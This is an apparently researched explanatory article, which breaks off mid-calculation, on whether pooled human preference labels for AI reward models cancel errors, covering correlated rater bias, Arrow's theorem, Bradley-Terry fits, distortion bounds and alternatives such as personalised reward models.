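The theorem also requires raters' errors to be independent, and an average accuracy above one half is not enough without this. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a confident error misleads most of them. They are still right 60% of the time overall, as before. But a majority vote of 101 raters will be right on nearly all of the first group and wrong on nearly all of the second, so it will be right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. Adding raters cannot raise this figure, because each new rater is likely to make the same mistake on the misleading questions.

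### Crowds that guess quantities

When a crowd estimates something measurable, researchers can check directly whether its errors cancel. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, examined a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where people guessed how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The median of the 787 legible guesses was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of less than 1%.

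*Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's working papers to correct both numbers, giving a median guess of 1,208 lb and a true weight of 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, and only one competitor did as well. Half of the guesses fell between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, and the standard deviation was about 62 lb. If the errors were independent and had no shared bias, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb. The result is consistent with those assumptions, but a single ox can't rule out some correlation between errors that happened not to shift the mean.

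The conditions were unusually good. Galton noted that the fee discouraged jokers, the prize gave everyone a reason to try, and no speeches had swayed the competitors. Some of them were butchers and farmers, and Perry-Coste (1907) objected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum* that this was a crowd of experts. Galton replied that there were too many competitors for most to be experts and that some guesses were wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this.

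Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions that few could answer exactly (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The table compares the true values with the arithmetic and geometric means of the students' first guesses. The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude, so guesses of 10 and 1,000 have an arithmetic mean of 505 and a geometric mean of 100.

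| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
| Length of the Swiss-Italian border | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

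The arithmetic mean was too high on every question because a few enormous guesses pulled it up. It was closer to the truth than an individual student's guess in only 21% of cases. The geometric mean, which averages the guesses on a logarithmic scale, was closer in 77% of cases, which is why Lorenz and colleagues call the crowd wise. But it was still too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. These students seem to have shared a tendency to underestimate, so a larger sample of similar students would probably have produced similar errors.

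The main experiment tested how people respond to learning one another's guesses. Each student sat in a cubicle, answered every question five times, and was paid for close answers. Between rounds, the 12 students in a session saw the average of all their guesses, everyone's individual guesses, or nothing. Those who saw other guesses moved towards one another, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also report that the students grew more confident as they converged, and that the truth more often lay near the edge of the range of guesses.

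A piece of algebra, the diversity prediction theorem, makes the result easier to interpret:

(average guess − truth)² = average of (guess − truth)² − average of (guess − average guess)²

For example, suppose the truth is 100 and the guesses are 80, 100 and 150. The average guess is 110, so its squared error, the left side, is 100. On the right, the individual squared errors average about 967, and subtracting the diversity of the guesses, about 867, also gives 100. If diversity falls while the error of the average stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. The students who moved towards the group therefore improved their own guesses on average without improving the group's. If raters discuss hard cases, their agreement would certainly rise and each rater's labels might improve, but the pooled result could stay as wrong as before.

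The theorem implies that the squared error of the average guess can't exceed the average squared error of the individual guesses. People sometimes cite this as proof that crowds are wise, but it is a modest result that holds for any set of guesses, including those about Swiss assaults, where the arithmetic mean was more than 14 times too high.

### An intuition that a whole crowd shares

In American football, a bookmaker's point spread is the number of points by which the stronger team must win for a bet on it to pay. A team that is 7 points better should beat a spread of 7 about half the time. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against spreads that the researchers had made unfair to the favourites, so a wise crowd would have backed the underdogs.

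The press release *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010) reports that bettors picked the favourite 89% of the time. When the researchers warned them that the spreads were too high, they still picked it 83% of the time. The bias also grew during the season, even though the bettors had money at stake and could see the results. Simmons and colleagues suggest that people credited their intuition when a favourite paid off and explained away the times it didn't.

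People probably make this error because they first ask who will win, which is easy, and let that answer decide the harder question of who will beat the spread. Everyone who follows football gives roughly the same answer to the easy question, so their errors on the harder one are in the same direction. If favourites beat the spread in 45% of games and the crowd backs the favourite in nearly all of them, the crowd will be right about 45% of the time, regardless of its size.

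Expertise doesn't seem to remove the intuition. Data Colada, a blog about behavioural research, describes a prediction contest among academics at the Wharton business school, all of whom picked significantly more favourites than underdogs. Shank's *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* found that the share of bets on the favourite rose with the number of people betting. Cancellation would predict the opposite, although the larger numbers may not cause the bias, since popular games may attract more casual bettors.

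When Simmons and colleagues asked fans to predict the difference in points instead of betting against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and wiser. The fans evidently knew enough to bet better than they did. Their shared error came from the form of the question, and changing the form corrected it, which recruiting more fans would not have done.

Some biases do cancel, even when everyone has them. In another post, Data Colada describes an experiment in which people guessed how many others bought each of 18 grocery products. For all 18, buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers, a pattern called the false consensus effect. Yet the average guesses correlated at 0.95 with the true percentages.

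The reason is that the bias pushes buyers and non-buyers in opposite directions. Suppose 30% of people buy detergent, and everyone's guess gives 80% of the weight to the truth and 20% to their own behaviour. Buyers will guess 44% and non-buyers 24%. Since 30% of the guessers are buyers, the average is 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 24, which is exactly 30. Everyone is biased and the crowd is right, provided it contains buyers and non-buyers in their true proportions. A crowd of buyers alone would settle on 44%. (The correlation of 0.95 doesn't establish that the average guesses were unbiased, because it would be the same if people overestimated every product by ten points.)

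### The dispute over uninformed voters

Political scientists have debated the same question for decades, because democracy seems to depend on the answer. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that public opinion can still be meaningful if most people answer policy questions more or less at random, as Converse believed, because random answers cancel in large samples. They examined some fifty years of American polls and found that collective opinion was mostly stable and that its changes usually made sense given events.

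Suppose that in an electorate of a million, 990,000 people vote by tossing a coin and the other 10,000 know which candidate is better. The coin-tossers will split almost evenly, with a typical margin of about a thousand votes, so the informed 1% will decide the election. Writers on the subject call this the miracle of aggregation.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan disputed the assumption that uninformed voters choose at random. If they lean 51 to 49 towards the worse candidate, their margin is 19,800 votes, which is enough to outvote the informed. Caplan argued that such leans are common, using a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists the same questions about the economy. The public was consistently more pessimistic than the economists and more suspicious of markets and foreign trade. Most of the gap remained after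 he controlled for differences such as income, job security and political views.

The two sides rely on different evidence. The stable averages that Page and Shapiro found show that noise cancels, but a constant bias would be equally stable. They accepted that misleading information from leaders or the media could push the whole public in one direction. Caplan measures bias directly by treating economists as the standard, but economists may share errors of their own. Critics can also object that some of the questions he uses concern values as well as facts.

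In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated how much voters' errors cancel by comparing American voters in six presidential elections with better-informed people who had similar social characteristics. He estimated that full information would have changed an individual's probability of supporting a given candidate by about ten percentage points on average. Many of these changes offset one another across the electorate, but sitting presidents still did almost five points better than they would have if all voters had been fully informed. The figures are rough, because well-informed people may differ from others in ways that Bartels could not measure, but they suggest that pooling removes much of the error and leaves enough to decide a close election.

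### Errors in the labels that train a reward model

Developers training a reward model often have only one label per pair of answers, and the pooling happens as the model learns patterns across many pairs. Wu tested how well this pooling handles errors by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons. In the main test, the swaps were random and affected 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

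The usual measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and the smaller model's accuracy was still above 61% after Wu swapped 30%. The margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, shrank much faster. The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's when 33% were.

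The Bradley-Terry model explains why the two measures come apart. If a fraction q of the labels is swapped at random, an answer that would have won with probability p now wins with probability

½ + (1 − 2q)(p − ½)

Suppose the short answer about sleep would win 73% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 1 in latent value. With 30% of labels swapped, it wins 59%, and the gap falls to 0.37. The short answer still wins most of the labels, so accuracy doesn't change. In principle, this holds as long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped.

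Random errors still matter when data are limited, because they shrink the preferred answer's lead and make it harder to detect. With 30% of labels swapped, a developer needs about six times as many labels to tell a narrow lead from a tie. Wu found that the smaller model changed its choice on 11% of test pairs after 10% of labels were swapped, and on 20% after 30% were swapped. Accuracy did not reflect the extent of these changes because some were from wrong to right. Some choices would probably have changed even if Wu had retrained the model on clean labels.

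The noise also strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. A plausible reason is that noise easily obscures the subtle pattern of quality but not the simpler pattern of length. For 50% swaps, the main text reports a correlation of 0.39 but an appendix reports 0.16, so it is unclear what happens when the labels contain no information. The rise up to 30% suggests that random label errors can still cause a systematic bias in a trained model.

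Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, chosen by margin. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the signal mostly intact, and the smaller model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the model changed its choice on 40%, close to the 44% with random labels.

Wu explains this by saying that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns, which is only partly convincing. The adjustment in each training step is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. This factor is 0.05 for a clear pair that the model already predicts at 95%, and 0.5 for a close pair. But if the clear pair's label is swapped, the factor is 0.95, so one might have expected swaps of clear pairs to do more damage.

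Careless raters would not produce the targeted pattern. A rater who can't decide between two similar answers is in effect guessing, and so gets about half of the close pairs right, whereas Wu reversed all of them. A shared bias would produce something closer to the targeted pattern. A modest bias towards long answers rarely overturns a clear preference, but it can decide most of the close pairs, always in favour of the longer answer.

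To test whether corrupted reward models lead to worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 requests and had each reward model pick the best of up to 64. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection helped, and with 50% swapped, it was no better than choosing at random. But the corrupted models' own scores rose as they chose from more answers, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The judge was also trained on fallible labels, so the result measures how far the corrupted models departed from the original one, and people might have rated the answers differently.

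A simulation allows a more direct comparison of random and systematic errors. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, used language models in place of people, with instructions to rate answers from 0 to 10 as a child, a professor, a chief executive and so on. They trained a further model to predict these ratings from ten automatic scores for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. It explained about 57% of the variation. The researchers then replaced some of the simulated raters with distorted versions, of three kinds:

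- some added random errors of about 3 points;
- some rated everything up to 2 points too high or too low;
- some avoided the extremes and squeezed their ratings into the range from 2 to 8.

The model still explained more than half of the variation when 30% of the raters made random errors. It explained less than 40% when half of the raters had either of the other distortions, and squeezing did the most harm. The random errors were individually the largest, so the size of the errors doesn't explain the difference. But the measure penalises a model for using the wrong part of the scale even when it ranks every answer correctly, so the damage to pairwise comparisons could be much smaller. Because the raters were simulated, the results don't show how common each distortion is among real raters.

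### Why raters make the same mistakes

Raters who never speak to one another can still make correlated errors because they have much else in common, most obviously their instructions. If the instructions give a long, thorough response as the example of a good answer, every rater may look for length. Raters also share an interface, and one that cuts off the end of long answers hides the same mistakes from all of them.

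Working conditions can have a similar effect. Raters who earn a fixed fee per label have a reason to skim, and skimming favours answers that look good at a glance. Raters with a common background can also share misconceptions. If most of them learned at school that people use only 10% of their brains, they will mark down an answer that says otherwise.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) discusses a less obvious source of bias, raters' state while they work. AI companies often hire raters through a small number of contractors, whose staff may share schedules, tools, policies and exposure to distressing material. The paper proposes that raters under strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval. If a fifth of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose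 the comforting answer, the share of pooled labels choosing that answer will rise by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. That shift would persist even if the raters' errors were independent.

Correlation adds a separate problem, which is that the developer has less information than the number of raters suggests. For groups of equal size m, in which any two members' errors have correlation r, N raters are worth

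N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk take 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, and get about 48. Suppose 55% of these raters choose the short answer. With 1,000 independent raters, the standard error would be 1.6 points and the lead over a tie would be convincing. With the equivalent of 48, the standard error is 7.2 points and the lead could easily be chance.

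These numbers are all illustrative. Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors of raters who label AI answers. The evidence that this kind of work causes strain comes mainly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, a different job that sometimes involves the same contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis. It predicts, for example, that raters' preferences will drift with exposure to distressing material. Stable preferences, after adjusting for changes in topic and instructions, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

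Giving raters different ways of reaching a judgement may make their errors less alike. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) reports two experiments in which people used decision aids, one on predicting inflation with 947 participants and one on an estimation game with 1,198. Crowds were more accurate when people chose their own aid than when the researchers assigned the same aids at random, and the gain came from more diverse errors. In labelling, developers usually write one detailed set of guidelines and train everyone to follow it, which reduces individual error but can increase shared error. Whether this helps overall depends on the number of raters. Uniform guidelines probably help with three labels per item, because individual error dominates, but with thousands of labels individual error has already almost vanished and nearly all the remaining error is shared.

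High agreement between raters doesn't show that their errors cancel, because shared errors, such as those from an anchor, also increase agreement. A developer can learn more by having groups with different contractors, instructions and screens rate the same answers. If raters agree more within groups than between them, and the groups are otherwise similar, the extra agreement probably comes from something the group shares. This comparison will not reveal a misconception common to every group.

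## Pooling raters who want different things

Suppose every rater has a settled preference, reads the question the same way, and makes only random errors, but the raters want different things. There is then no single value for an average to approach. The fifth premise is that the pooling rule returns what the raters want. Whether it holds here depends on what the result is supposed to measure.

### Majorities that go in a circle

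A single rater whose mood changes can make circular choices, and so can a group whose members each have one fixed ranking. Suppose three raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of two to one then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Whichever answer a developer picks, there is another that two of the three raters prefer. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, the same year he published his jury theorem.

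The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked which procedures can turn people's individual rankings into a collective one while meeting five conditions:

1. The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
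3. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
4. There is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.
5. The collective order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

With three or more options and at least two people, no procedure meets all five conditions. If the raters' rankings are similar enough, majority voting won't produce a circular ranking, but a developer who chooses a rule before seeing the labels can't count on that.

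The theorem also assumes that the procedure receives only rankings, not how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. Arrow excluded strength of preference because he thought adding one person's satisfaction to another's made no sense. Procedures that use grades, or values comparable between people, can avoid the theorem's impossibility result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, uses Arrow's theorem to argue against pooled training but concedes that his conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which fits numerical rewards.

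When raters give only rankings, people usually drop the fifth condition, which leaves many possible rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, whom we can treat as raters.

| Number of raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
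| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an answer two points for each rater who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked-pairs method uses the pairwise majorities, which form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, and puts B first. Each answer therefore wins under one of these three respectable rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that results in the field suggest no single method is best in all situations.

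### What a Bradley-Terry fit measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model to their labels are using a voting rule, the Borda count. They define an answer's Borda count as its average chance of winning when a random rater compares it with another answer. If raters compare all pairs equally often and the supply of labels is unlimited, the fitted latent values rank the answers by Borda count.

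This is because the fit finds the latent values at which each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher latent value has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins. When all raters share one set of latent values, the order of the fitted values is also their order of preference. When they don't, the fit still returns one number per answer, but the order of those numbers shows only which answers win more often.

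In the example with 23 raters, C wins 25 of its 46 comparisons, B wins 24 and A wins 20. A reward model trained on these labels would score C highest, although 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C. If the developer had left out A, which nobody was proposing to use, B would have come first, so the raters' opinions of A determine whether B or C ranks higher.

The result also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine two equally common types of rater. One type values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first and 4 for the third. It also wins most often if the third answer makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but if that share rises to 4%, the first answer wins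 most often. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and the effect persists with infinitely many labels.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether this matters outside invented examples by estimating how much different groups of respondents valued each option in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the winner on 136 (9%). These are opinion polls rather than comparisons of AI answers, and the values are estimates.

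### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B by 2 units of latent value, and 40% prefer B to A by 4 units. The Bradley-Terry formula says that raters in the majority will choose A 88% of the time and raters in the minority 2% of the time. A's share of all the labels is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.54

so A wins about 54% of comparisons, and the fitted model puts it ahead by 0.14. But the average difference in value is

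0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

which favours B. The pooled labels and the average disagree about which answer is better.

This happens because a label records only which answer the rater chose. A rater who prefers B by 4 already chooses it 98% of the time, and one who prefers it by 40 can hardly choose it more often. A would still win 53% of comparisons however strongly the minority felt.

The labels depend somewhat on the strength of people's preferences. If the majority preferred A by only 1 unit, its members would choose A 73% of the time, and B would win 55% of all comparisons. Random errors create this dependence, because people with weak preferences make more of them. If everyone were perfectly consistent, A would get 60% of the labels however little the majority cared.

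Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The poorer students may need the grant to afford college, but most labels will favour leaving it out.

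Favouring the average can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Arrow's objection also applies, because the average makes sense only if a unit of value means the same for everyone. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 4 units means only that the rater chooses that answer 98% of the time. A consistent rater with nothing at stake could score as high as a student whose education depends on the grant. Averaging latent values therefore gives more weight to the people who care most only if they are also the most consistent.

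Pooling can also favour a compromise that hardly anyone strongly prefers. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones.

| Rater type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

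The medium summary has the lowest average value but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley-Terry fit ranks it first. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the ranking is for. A newspaper that must print one summary for all its readers might accept the medium one as the least objectionable. A chatbot can write a different summary for each person, so there is less reason to give everyone the medium one.

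### What one label per rater cannot reveal

If each rater gives one anonymous label, no analysis can reliably recover which option has the higher average value. Compare the population above, in which 60% mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B, with one in which everybody prefers A by 0.14. A wins 54% of comparisons in both, so the labels have the same distribution, but B has the higher average value in the first population and A has it in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine how options rank by average value.

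Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They give every rater values between 0 and 1, with β again standing for raters' consistency. The distortion of a pooling method is the best average value that any model could have achieved, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. If each rater gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

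(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

When β is 5, this is about 2.5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose a fifth of raters value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is 0.20, and every other answer's is 0.08. Yet A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the first group nearly always chooses it and the rest choose it somewhat less than half the time. The pooled labels look the same as if nobody had a preference, so a developer using them to pick from a long list of answers will probably miss A, even though its average value is two and a half times that of the others.

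The Bradley-Terry fit has a weaker guarantee than the best possible method. Its distortion can exceed the minimum that the best method guarantees, but not the square of that minimum. The square is about 6.4 when β is 5.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour, which makes the worst case much worse. Suppose most comparisons set A or B against a popular answer C, which the original model almost never writes. The fitted scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C, although the trained model must in practice choose between A and B. If a tiny minority loves B enough to choose it over C, B can score higher than A even when nearly everyone else prefers A to B. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

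These are worst cases, built from populations chosen to make the method fail, and they don't show how much value pooling usually loses. Gölz and colleagues note that the same theory applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' choices between anonymous language models. The top-ranked model wins most often, but another model might be worth more to the average user.

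### What more labels from each rater make possible

The two populations looked identical with one label per rater, but a second label from each rater makes them easy to tell apart because it shows whether a disagreement is stable. Suppose we ask each rater to compare A and B twice, far enough apart that the slips are independent. If everyone prefers A by 0.14, the chance that a rater chooses A both times is 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%. In the divided population it is 47%, because most of those who choose A once belong to the majority and will probably choose it again.

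Shirali and colleagues use this idea without asking anyone the same question twice. They train a model on pairs of labels, each pair from one rater, and use it to estimate how widely raters' preferences differ on a given comparison. They use that estimate to correct the training of the language model. The developer needs to know that two labels came from the same person, but not who that person is. The correction is approximate and doesn't always recover the order of the averages.

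With a label from every type of rater on every comparison, the average can be recovered exactly. Take five raters, three who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 4, and keep only the comparisons on which all five choose the same answer. Multiplying their individual odds gives

exp(3 × 2 − 2 × 4) = exp(−2)

so they agree on B about 7.4 times as often as they agree on A. Dividing the exponent by five gives −0.4, the average difference in value. However, these five raters would agree only about once in 540 comparisons, and the method discards all the others. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any method that trains the language model directly on the labels must discard disagreements in this way if it is to be sure of finding the average. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but costs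 more.

Collecting more labels from each rater doesn't remove the conflict between majorities and averages. With a slight change to Gölz and colleagues' example, A loses to every other answer by a narrow majority but still has the highest average value. A rule that always picks the answer with the highest average value must therefore sometimes pick one that loses every head-to-head vote, which most voting theorists would count as a defect.

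### Who gains and who loses

An average can also hide how the benefits are distributed. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, studied this by fitting separate preferences to each person in four datasets. They assumed that the value a person places on an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that people use the model for the same kinds of request that the raters labelled.

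Under these assumptions, a model trained on pooled labels has the same average effect on everyone as a lottery in which a randomly drawn rater chooses the answer to each request. In the example of the mild majority and the strong minority, the model would give answer A 54% of the time and B 46%, so the minority keeps some influence. This assumes the model chooses answers with the fitted probabilities. If the developer instead trains it hard to maximise its score, it will give A nearly every time.

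Wojtowicz and colleagues studied 2,387 raters from Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected in five countries. Pooled training left some raters worse off than if the model had chosen between the answers at random, and so did maximising the average value. Requiring that nobody fall below a set floor protected these raters but lowered the average, mostly because of a small number of people whose preferences were hard to accommodate. Some of the apparent harm may be estimation error, since the researchers described each person's preferences with 15 numbers and the dataset averages only about 65 comparisons per rater.

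People in Community Alignment and the Moral Machine often wanted opposite things, while people in datasets on allocating kidneys and donated food mostly wanted the same things but gave them different weights. A lottery can lose nearly all of the achievable value when a tiny group with overwhelming preferences opposes an almost indifferent majority, but none of the four datasets had this structure.

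An appendix to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* derives a formula for how one rater's labels affect everybody's welfare. It multiplies how far the rater's choices on a question differ from the model's by how much that question matters to people once the model is in use. Pooling therefore does the most damage on important questions where the raters are unlike the people affected, as with the Pell Grant if few raters are poor.

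### Other ways to pool, and what they cost

One option is to replace the Borda count with another voting rule. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat in more than half of comparisons. For the 23 raters, the mixture is 27% A, 64% B and 9% C, so C, which a Bradley-Terry fit ranks first, would appear least often. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest distortion possible with one label per rater, even when developers limit how far training can move the model. However, the same request may get a different answer each time. The method also doesn't help the strong minority when there are only two answers, because it always picks the one with more than half of the labels.

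Another rule, MaxMin, chooses the option that is best for the worst-off group, but comparisons can't show which group that is. Suppose group X prefers A by 2 and group Y prefers B by 4. Adding 10 to all of X's values changes none of its choices but makes Y the worst-off group, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to all of Y's values instead makes the rule pick A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says methods of this kind make the pooling rule more explicit, but cautions that some of the work is still in preprint.

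A developer can instead keep one reward model but have it return a range of values for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some labels record which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases. A model that returned a range and marked down answers with a wide one preferred the harmful answer in 13% of cases, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. But marking down answers with a wide range would be wrong in the Pell Grant example, because an answer containing information that matters greatly to a few students and bores the rest would also have a wide range.

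Training a separate model for each group avoids forcing everyone into one ranking. In a small controlled test, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) found that training on each group's preferences separately raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, also found that group-specific reward models fit each group better, but left open whether the gain justifies the extra computing.

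Separate models also leave each group with fewer labels, and someone has to decide what the groups are. Demographic groups are an unpromising choice because most of the variation in preferences is between people in the same group. The position paper for personalised models argues for fitting a model to each person instead, because losses add up for people whose tastes are unusual in several respects. If 30% of people are in the minority on each of three unrelated qualities, such as formality, detail and style, then about 66% are in the minority on at least one of them.

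Personalisation can't help when one decision must apply to many people, such as who gets a kidney. Shirali and colleagues add that one shared model may be better when a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

For shared decisions, a developer can choose the raters more carefully. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of the people affected, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting those people elect representatives. A representative panel would include poorer students, but they would still be a minority, and the panel would still need a pooling rule. If its members can talk to one another, the poorer students can at least explain why the grant matters, which they can't do by labelling alone.

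Raters who know their labels will shape a decision also have a reason to misreport their preferences. Among the 23 raters, nine prefer B, then C, then A. If just two of them pretend to prefer A to C, the Borda scores become 24 for B, 23 for C and 22 for A, so their favourite, B, wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider this a major problem for current chatbots, but expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people contest.

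### The case for a single score

Most of these problems disappear when people agree on which answer is better. If every type of rater prefers the accurate answer to the wrong one, a Bradley-Terry fit, a majority vote and an average all rank the accurate one first, even if some raters prefer it much more strongly than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit and the average also give the same order when raters disagree, provided that their opinions of each answer vary independently around its average, with the same distribution for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people far more than others, as information about the grant does.

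A single score can also come close to the average when raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations, and trained a reward model on their pooled labels. The model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs. Training on unanimous labels from all three types raised this to 93.9%. This is a modest improvement, and such labels would be far more expensive to collect from people.

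The single score is also simple and inexpensive, because a developer needs only one label per comparison, one reward model and no information about the raters or the user. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that training towards one fixed objective works well when the objective is well defined and stable, such as following instructions under a set policy, but makes the model less adaptable to other aims when the objective is uncertain.

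Users can supply some of the missing information in their requests. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn that a short answer is better when someone asks for a quick tip and a plan is better when someone asks for a plan. One model can then represent both preferences, because the requests differ. This doesn't work for users who don't know what to ask for, such as a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant.

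## Correcting biased labels, and which preference counts as true

Randomising the order of two answers removes most of the effect of position, but it does nothing about a bias towards long or confident answers. A developer can try to correct existing labels that have such a bias. Some methods identify raters who disagree with the rest, some model one particular bias, and some give less weight to suspicious labels. All of them need a standard for what the label should have been, and economists and philosophers disagree about that standard.

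### Inferring accuracy from agreement

If a developer knew the right label for every pair of answers, they could count each rater's mistakes and trust the accurate raters more. Usually nobody knows the right labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates anyway, using medical records in which the patient's true response was unavailable. *DAiSEE* (2016), a project in which raters judged how bored or engaged people in video clips looked, describes the method as a loop:

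1. Guess the right label for each item from the raters' labels, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Guess the right labels again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose the loop has settled on one rater who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time. The accurate rater chooses the short answer about sleep and the other two choose the long one. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of the short one are

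(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

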